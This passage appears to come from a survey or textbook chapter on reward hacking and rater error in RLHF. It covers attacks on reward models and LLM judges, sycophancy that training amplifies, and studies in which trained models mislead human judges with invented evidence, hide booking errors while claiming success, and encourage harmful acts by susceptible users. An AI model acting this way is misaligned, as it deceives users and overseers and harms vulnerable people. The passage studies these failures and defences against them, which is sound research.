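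A policy can learn to exploit a judge's weakness for a phrase only if it produces the phrase often enough, so developers can't predict exploitation from the weakness alone. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied the rate at which the policy produced each phrase by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In 12 of their 36 main training runs the policy learned to exploit the judge, and each time it began with the phrase that had the highest product. That phrase had the highest acceptance rate in only six of the 12.

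All 12 runs used hard problems. The training method compares each response with seven others to the same prompt, so an accepted response gets more weight in the update when the others fail. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that response gets a weight of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 each if it accepts six. On hard problems, a response that uses a trick is often the only one in its group that the judge accepts, so it gets the larger weight.

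A judge's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. Two facts make the result less alarming. First, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the phrases in the policy's fine-tuning data, because only 19 of about 175,000 responses from the original policy contained anything similar. Without planting, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. Second, the newest judge they tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted essentially only one of their 14 strings.

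### Adv-RM, from attack to training data

Leike and colleagues proposed training agents to look for weaknesses in a reward model, having the user review what the agents found, and adding the reviewed cases to the training data. They worried that this might require too many labels to be practical. Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), uses a second reward model instead of a human reviewer to identify high-scoring responses that are probably bad.

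Adv-RM first trains an attacker, which is a language model whose reward is

target's score − λ × second model's score.

The attacker gets this reward only if the target scores its response above the average for the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Otherwise it gets a much lower reward. Bukharin and colleagues gave the second model's score a heavy weight, trying values of λ from 8 to 12, which drives the attacker towards responses that the second model scores very low. They did this because rewarding any disagreement between the two reward models could also reward responses that both score highly but to different degrees.

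The researchers then filtered the attacker's output, keeping a response only if the target still scored it above average and the disagreement was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. They paired each remaining response with an ordinary answer from the starting model and labelled the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked it and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

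They first tried the attack on three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the targeted reward model scored the attacker's response above a second response, but a judge preferred the second.

| Reward model attacked | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge | Typical winning response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
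| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Has no punctuation |

The paper summarizes these results as success rates of over 80%, which slightly overstates the last row. The human figures come from four annotators and 50 responses per method, so they could easily be off by several points. The low figure for Llama 405B on the second reward model may mean that the gibberish also fooled the judge.

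For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues also trained policies against each reward model for three times as long as was useful. Based on the human judges' verdicts, only 18% to 24% of the resulting responses were successful attacks. In the researchers' simulated experiments, such policies often wrote good answers with quirks such as too much formatting. Ordinary overoptimization is therefore much worse at finding a reward model's errors than an attacker trained to find them, and a developer who watches only for symptoms of overoptimization will underestimate how many errors the reward model contains.

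Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another. There was some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. The errors are specific to each reward model, so a second one can expose them.

### When disagreement between reward models is informative

The method depends on disagreement between reward models being a sign of low quality, and Bukharin and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a gold reward model. They trained two reward models on the same gold-labelled data with different random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses from the trained attacker. In a linear fit, disagreement therefore accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in gold score among ordinary responses and 49% among the attacker's.

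Two reward models trained on the same data differ slightly on familiar text. These differences are more or less accidental, so they are as likely to affect a good answer as a bad one. But the attacker's responses get a high score from the target model and a very low one from the second model. When two models differ that much, at least one must be badly wrong, and for responses like these it was usually the target.

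Some developers use an ensemble of reward models and subtract a penalty for disagreement from the reward throughout training. Judging by these figures, such a penalty would mostly add noise while the policy writes ordinary text. Adv-RM instead uses disagreement to find extreme cases and then trains a single reward model on them.

### What the retrained reward models achieved

Bukharin and colleagues trained policies against reward models with and without the added pairs. With real preference data, policies trained against Adv-RM's reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with ordinary RLHF. In the simulated setting, however, the best gold score a policy reached was only slightly higher with Adv-RM than without it. A developer who could tell exactly when to stop training would therefore gain little from Adv-RM, but finding that point with real raters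 is expensive.

RewardBench, a predecessor of RewardBench 2, barely shows the difference, with the retrained reward model scoring 84.0 and the ordinary one 83.3. Two rounds of the method bring total compute to about three times that of standard RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacker's responses are so alike that the reward model overfits to them.

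Adv-RM trains against one attacker, and a reward model that resists it may still be vulnerable to a different attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied this problem in reward models and in two kinds of search model, retrievers and rerankers, which score how relevant a passage is to a query. All of these models score text, so the same test applies to each. An attack succeeds if it makes the model score a worse text above a better one, or if inserting an irrelevant sentence raises a text's score.

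Training against one family of attacks often did not protect against another. Training against small edits, such as misspellings or swapped words, gave little reliable protection against inserted sentences, and for rerankers it was associated with more successful insertions. Reward models were a partial exception, since training them against inserted sentences also made them harder to fool with small edits.

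A combination of methods usually gave the broadest protection. When an attacker could make up to 512 successive edits to a rejected response, the combination changed the results for reward models as follows.

| Attack on the reward model | Success before training | Success after combined training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple edits to characters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word swaps guided by the reward model's own gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
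| Plausible word swaps proposed by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The plausible swaps still worked nearly every time, although the attacker needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. A policy in training doesn't edit its responses hundreds of times while checking the score after each change, so these rates overstate the danger in RLHF. They are more useful for comparing reward models than for predicting how often hacking will occur.

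The effect on RLHF was modest. Tamber and colleagues trained policies based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against both versions of the reward model and had Gemini 3 Flash compare their answers. With β = 0.02, the judge preferred the policy from the adversarially trained reward model 46% of the time and the other policy 40%; the rest were ties. With β = 0.01, the split was 46% to 43%. The better policies also stayed closer to the starting model. A reward model with stronger adversarial training predicted ordinary preferences slightly worse than the one without any, yet it produced better policies.

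### What the labels assume

Adv-RM labels the ordinary response as better than the adversarial one in every training pair it adds. Nobody checks these labels, and they are sometimes wrong. For the two Nemotron models, the human judges agreed that the attacker's response was worse in 79% to 83% of cases. If the training pairs came from attacks on those models, the judges would not agree with about one label in five.

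Even when every label is right, the added pairs don't train the reward model to recognise which ordinary responses are good. In the Great Wall example, if Adv-RM finds the nonsense text, it will pair it with an ordinary response that the target scores above average, which could be the flattering falsehood. The label would then correctly rank the falsehood above the nonsense. Learning this would correct the score of the nonsense, but no added pair compares the falsehood with the honest correction.

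The attacker's reward also strongly discourages flattery. Suppose that the second reward model learned from the same raters and gives the flattering falsehood 0.8, as the target does, but gives the nonsense −2.0. With λ = 10, the attacker earns 0.8 − 8 = −7.2 for the falsehood and 1.4 + 20 = 21.4 for the nonsense. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response if all the reward models score it highly. Flattery that the raters like is such a case, so the method gives no reason to expect less sycophancy.

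Adv-RM avoids human review by treating the starting model's ordinary answers as good, so its labels contain no new information about true value. The training methods of Tamber and colleagues depend on a similar assumption. Most of them penalize the reward model for scoring a corrupted text above the original, whether or not the original was good. The user review that Leike and colleagues proposed could have added information, because a person would have judged each discovered response, although that person might also like flattery.

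## How raters' own errors are learned and amplified

A reward model that predicts raters perfectly also learns their mistakes, and training can make the behaviour those mistakes reward far more common than the raters' votes would suggest. Most research on this problem concerns sycophancy, which is often an error of preference, but errors of competence affect the policy in the same way.

### From a mild preference to a strong habit

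Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model can give only two responses, one that agrees and one that corrects the user. Raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time, which again means a score gap of 0.41 if the reward model fits their preferences perfectly. The starting model agrees 30% of the time, and ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.41/β). The last column repeats the calculation for a model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time.

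| β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Agreement, from 30% | Agreement, from 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 96% | 37% |

At β = 0.1, the policy that started at 30% corrects the user only 4% of the time, although 40% of the raters' votes went to the correction. The reward model's score gap is exactly the one those votes imply, so the reward model is not in error, and even unlimited further votes from the same raters would not change the gap.

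Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let g be 1 for a response that agrees with the false belief and 0 for any other. For a given prompt, ideal training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(reward/β)) / average of exp(reward/β),

where the covariance and the average both run over the starting model's responses. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when agreement goes together with a high exponentiated reward. The formula can also be written as

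p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀),

where p is the starting share of agreeing responses, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(reward/β) among agreeing and correcting responses. In the example with β = 1, setting the correction's reward to zero gives m₁ = 1.5 and m₀ = 1. The change is 0.21 × 0.5 / 1.15, or 9 percentage points, which takes agreement from 30% to 39%.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost always corrects the user, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that such a model is practically safe from the effect. The last column of the table shows that this is true only when optimization is weak. A model that agrees 1% of the time barely changes at β = 1 but agrees 37% of the time at β = 0.1.

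For best-of-N, they prove that the change is N × Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response. In the two-response example, if the starting model agrees 30% of the time, best-of-4 agrees 76% of the time and best-of-10 agrees 97% of the time, no matter how slightly the raters prefer agreement.

A real prompt has many possible agreeing and correcting responses, so Shapira and colleagues summarize the raters' bias as an average over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. For each pair, they take the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. When the average is positive, weak optimization increases sycophancy.

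Agreeing responses can win most comparisons with corrections and still have negative average log odds of winning. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log odds are about −0.09, so very weak optimization makes sycophancy slightly rarer. By β = 1, however, agreement has risen from 30% to 37%, because the exponential gives most weight to the higher-scoring agreeing responses and almost none to the fawning ones. A developer who compared only the two groups' average scores would have wrongly predicted a fall.

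### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often existing reward models favour agreement with a false belief. They took questions with known answers and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the user's belief and 64 that corrected it. The researchers then scored the responses with open reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The share was similar for reward models of 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

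Next they divided the prompts by whether agreement or corrections had scored higher, and ran best-of-N on responses from a different model. For most prompts, corrections had scored higher, and increasing N made the responses less sycophantic and more truthful. For the rest, where agreement had scored higher, increasing N had the opposite effect.

The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect the encouraging tone of the supportive responses, since the researchers produced the two groups by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. The experiment also can't show whether the raters or the reward models made the mistake. One of the prompts is about whether muscle can turn into fat. If a small reward model hasn't learned the answer, it can't reward a correction for being right, even if every rater would have.

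A behaviour that raters dislike can also spread if the starting model's better responses tend to show it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a model so that its good responses to prompts containing "can you" tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. When given pairs with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the response without "AI" 79% of the time. Yet in 41% of the training pairs only the preferred response mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the rejected one did.

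Reinforcement learning and DPO each raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. The share also rose when best-of-N used outside reward models with no bias towards the word, because the better response usually contained it. The effect disappeared when the researchers made responses with and without the word equally good.

Hahm and colleagues built the correlation into the model on purpose, and few natural correlations will be so strong. But the problem is general, because comparisons don't record raters' reasons. If agreeing responses win, raters may like the agreement, or those responses may be better written. Attributing the result to rater error requires some way to separate these two explanations.

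### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, attempted this separation with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of crowdworkers' comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a win, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but at β = 0.1, a preference of 56% to 44% multiplies the odds of producing the preferred response by about 11.

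Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They generated persuasive sycophantic answers and used a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) to pick the best of 4,096. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

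Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern. They generally chose the correction that came with an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers did not let them look anything up, so they probably chose wrongly more often because they couldn't tell which answer was right than because they liked flattery.

All five assistants tested were sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for instance, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer. Best-of-N sampling against the Claude 2 preference model reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy measured, while reinforcement learning increased two of them. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

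More recent evidence makes the raters look less biased. Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so counting how many preferred responses agree with the user mixes good agreement with bad. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to label how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time in tests on separate examples. The researchers applied the model to HH-RLHF, to votes from the public model-comparison site Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a set of ratings from five countries.

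| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, but when ties are excluded, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in the first two datasets, about the same as in the worked example above. Whether that is a problem depends on which claims the winning responses agreed with. In HH-RLHF, agreeable responses won more often than disagreeable ones by 14.5 percentage points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which suggests that the raters were mostly reasonable. For the invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, larger than for valid factual claims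 there, and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who didn't write the prompts would be less biased. The voters also usually compare two different models, so some of the winners may have been better in other ways. Even so, one would expect flattery to work best with invalid moral claims, and a 23-point excess means that the more agreeable response won at least 62% of the untied comparisons.

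Accurate ratings can also lead to sycophancy. If most users in the data are right, raters will correctly reward agreement, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility. The reward model would then make errors by giving high scores to responses that agree with false claims. New ratings of responses to mistaken users could correct these errors.

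When an AI does the rating, its instructions can introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social-harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, half on rubrics that emphasized one of 20 values and half on rubrics that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10, and it was still growing at step 1,000. They had chosen the 20 values for their likely effect on sycophancy. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

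### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a widely used product is OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model in ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April it had seen that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

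The longer account describes a reward that combined several signals, to which the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Invented numbers show how a modest change in weighting could reverse which answer is rewarded more. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.2 higher than an agreeing answer, while user ratings score the agreeing answer 0.6 higher. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.04. At 30%, the agreeing answer leads by the same amount, and optimization starts to favour agreement.

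Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and it released the model because of the users' reactions. The user trial worked much like the endorsement test, so it could have exposed a reward-model error but not an error in the users' own preferences.

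OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company said memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases. User ratings are a likely cause, but how much they contributed is unknown.

### Strain that raters share

Raters' preferences may also depend on their working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people who label distressing material under pressure may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of the ratings come from raters in this state, and the state raises their preference for such responses by δ, the overall preference for them rises by f × δ.

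For example, if 20% of ratings shift by 15 percentage points toward the comforting response, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.12, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of that response by 3.3. Random disagreement averages out as ratings accumulate, but this shift doesn't, because it always favours the comforting response.

Checking whether raters agree won't reveal a shift they share. Shared conditions also reduce how much developers can learn from a large workforce. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

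All of this is a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data showing that strain has changed anyone's preference ratings. They propose checking whether raters choose validating responses more often as their exposure to distressing content grows. Only a company with individual raters' records could do this.

### Wrong answers that look right

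In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes raters' errors of competence more common. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

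The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they lacked enough human ratings, so they designed a reward that imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the models for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts did with each other (0.63).

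People then judged the models' work from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 judges of the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts. The last column shows false approvals, the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

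| Task and reward | Change in approval rate | Judges' error rate | False approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, while false approvals rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 points in the last. In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than chance. They made no less effort after the models' training. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

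Wen and colleagues read the outputs to see how they misled people. Before training, a false argument often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards it was more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first. Some passed every test a judge wrote. One of these passed only 27% of the full set of tests. In that case the untrained model's program, also wrong, passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

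The policies were trained on an automatic reward, without ratings from these judges. The judges then approved the results, so the high scores for wrong answers largely pass the endorsement test. In a control run that rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the judges had only a few minutes, and the experiment doesn't show how experts with more time would have done.

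Wen and colleagues tried to detect such answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They strengthened the method and tried many settings, but it did little better than chance on the model they had trained. In earlier work, a probe had scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is chance, at identifying bad code from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger. One possible reason for the difference is that the sleeper agent had two distinct modes for the probe to tell apart, whereas ordinary training had made the wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' model look better without creating a separate mode for deception.

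### Raters who see only part of the work

Wen and colleagues' judges could see the whole answer but lacked the time to check it. When a model uses tools or works on a computer, raters may not see everything it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their hypothetical rater sees a log, forms a belief about what happened and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons from this rater, standard RLHF learns how good the work looks to the rater.

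In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software. The values used here are invented. The installation works half the time, and a success is worth 6. A failure is worth −4 if the log shows the error, but −5 if the assistant suppresses the error message, because the user then doesn't know there is something to repair. The true average value is therefore 1 if the assistant reports errors and 0.5 if it hides them.

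When the log contains no message about the installation, the rater can't tell whether it failed or the assistant never tried it. Not trying is worth 0, so a rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure will value the empty log at −0.5. Hiding errors then appears to be worth (6 − 0.5)/2 = 2.75, compared with 1 for reporting them, so training favours hiding them. Training favours reporting only if the rater is more than 80% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues calculated the switching point for their version of the example, and a simulated learner changed its behaviour at exactly that point.

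They also proved a general result for cases where the same events always produce the same log. Take a policy that is ideal by true value but not by the ratings, and another that is ideal by the ratings but not by true value. Compared with the first policy, the second must show at least one of two faults:

- Deceptive inflation means that raters overestimate its work more, as they do when it hides errors.
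- Overjustification means that it gives up true value so that raters underestimate it less. An assistant might print long logs that the user doesn't want, because the rater would otherwise suspect that it had done nothing.

The theory assumes a rater who has the right values and reasons consistently from what they see, so errors come only from missing information and, in some cases, from mistaken beliefs about how the model behaves. A perfect reasoner who knew the model's policy exactly would give ratings that were correct on average. Real raters can't know the policy exactly, partly because training keeps changing it.

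Knowing precisely what raters see and believe helps, but it may not be enough. In the installation example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings can reveal only an average value for the two cases, however many comparisons there are. Lang and colleagues tested four versions of their examples. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those to luck, while standard training found it in none.

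### Policies that single out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed similar concealment in a language model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

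In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Users whom the researchers described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while those described as independent did not. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

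Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula helps explain why such a small minority can matter. The formula applies to each prompt separately, and here the prompt includes clues about the user. For a prompt from a susceptible user, encouragement scores higher, so ideal training favours it however rare such prompts are. In practice, a policy needs enough examples to learn the difference, and in this experiment 2% was enough.

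Averages and small samples can easily miss this behaviour. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their manipulative models and often found no substantial increase. But their experiment made targeting easy by writing the clues into each user's description and simulating users who reliably rewarded harmful advice. It shows that training on user ratings can produce targeting, but it did not measure how common susceptible users are or how clearly they reveal themselves.

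Newer commercial models also respond to information about the user, though much more mildly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,300 messages written to provoke inappropriate agreement. Without any information about the user, the models' rates of sycophancy ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so developers can keep it very low, at least on this test. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate for all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

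The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34% of the time on average) than with users who seemed very open to it (14%). Raters in the human preference data also favoured agreeable responses more strongly when users were less open to disagreement. The models may have learned this pattern from ratings, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the human data to test this.

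## Whether defences against reward-model errors also stop rater errors

Adv-RM searches for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it cannot find flattery that both score highly. Four other common defences against reward-model errors are to average the scores of several reward models, penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model, train the reward model on more comparisons, and collect fresh ratings of the policy's latest responses. There is a short argument that these probably won't stop rater errors either.

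The argument's first premise is that these defences act when a response is unlike the training data or when separately trained reward models disagree about it, since both are signs that a reward model's score is unreliable. The second is that a bias shared by raters gives neither sign, because agreeable answers are common in the training data and every reward model fitted to the same raters learns to favour them.

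The first premise fits ensembles and the KL penalty fairly well. It fits the other two defences less well, because more comparisons and fresh ratings bring the score closer to the raters' judgement. Another version of the argument covers all four defences. They use scores, ratings and the starting model's probabilities, but no information about true value. In the Great Wall example, the raters give the flattering falsehood 0.9, although its true value is −0.5. Each defence would have treated it the same way if its true value had been 0.9. Any reduction in rater error is therefore a side effect, and its size depends on the defence.

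### Ensembles

Suppose nine reward models all overrate an agreeable answer by 0.4, because their raters do, and each also has an independent error of typical size 0.9. Averaging the nine scores divides the independent error by √9, to 0.3, but leaves the shared bias at 0.4. With 81 models, the independent error would be 0.1 and the bias would still be 0.4. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.9 in the answer's favour multiplies its odds by about 8,100, and an error of 0.3 multiplies them by about 20. The shared bias multiplies them by about 55 with or without the ensemble.

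More cautious ways of combining the scores don't change this. Taking the lowest of the nine scores instead of the mean lowers the result by about 1.3 on average, whether or not the answer is agreeable, so the agreeable answer keeps its advantage of 0.4.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration, with real preference data, that similarly accurate reward models can disagree about which response is best. The researchers pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different best responses out of 16 more than half the time.

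Averaging several reward models helped on a summarization task. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that shared a pretraining run, and to 90% with an ensemble of five from different pretraining runs.

Some errors survived even in the more varied ensembles. After reinforcement learning, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

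These errors have different origins. Lists were about as common in the answers raters rejected as in those they preferred, so the list habit looks like an error that the reward models shared but the raters didn't. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolated in the same way far from their training data. If so, the first premise overstates what ensembles can do, because the reward models may agree even on an unfamiliar response.

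*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves the general result for reward models drawn independently from the same training process. As the number of models n grows, the policy trained on their mean score approaches the policy that the process's average reward would produce, and the expected difference in quality shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large enough ensemble therefore solves the problem if the average reward is right, but if that average is biased, the policy approaches the one that the biased reward would produce. The paper measures bias against users' preferences, but the proof also holds when bias is measured against true value, in which case rater error is part of the bias.

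The guarantee is also weak for small ensembles under strong optimization. The 1/√n is multiplied by a factor that, in the worst case, grows exponentially as β falls. For scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, this factor can reach about 5 billion.

Disagreement is a poor guide to how much error remains. For J judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives

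variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The second formula assumes that no judge is generally more lenient than the others on a given prompt. As ρ approaches 1, disagreement between the judges falls to zero, which can make the panel look most reliable just as its mean score becomes no better than a single judge's.

The first formula also implies that J judges are worth only J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine AI judges, so the nine are worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

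*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that, without outside evidence or further assumptions, no analysis of judges' scores can detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives an answer 0.8, it may be worth 0.8, or it may be worth −0.5, with a shared error of 1.3. In the paper's tests on school mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each, panels of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. None of five alternative ways of using the scores clearly beat the plain mean.

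### The KL penalty

The KL penalty is large for responses the starting model would rarely have written. For a policy that always gives one kind of response, the penalty is β × ln(1/p), where p is the starting model's probability of giving that kind. At β = 0.1, this would rule out the gibberish that outscored GPT-5. But if the starting model already agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, the penalty for always agreeing is only 0.12. When 60% of raters prefer agreement, raising the rate of agreement from 30% to 100% increases the average reward by 0.28, which is more than the penalty.

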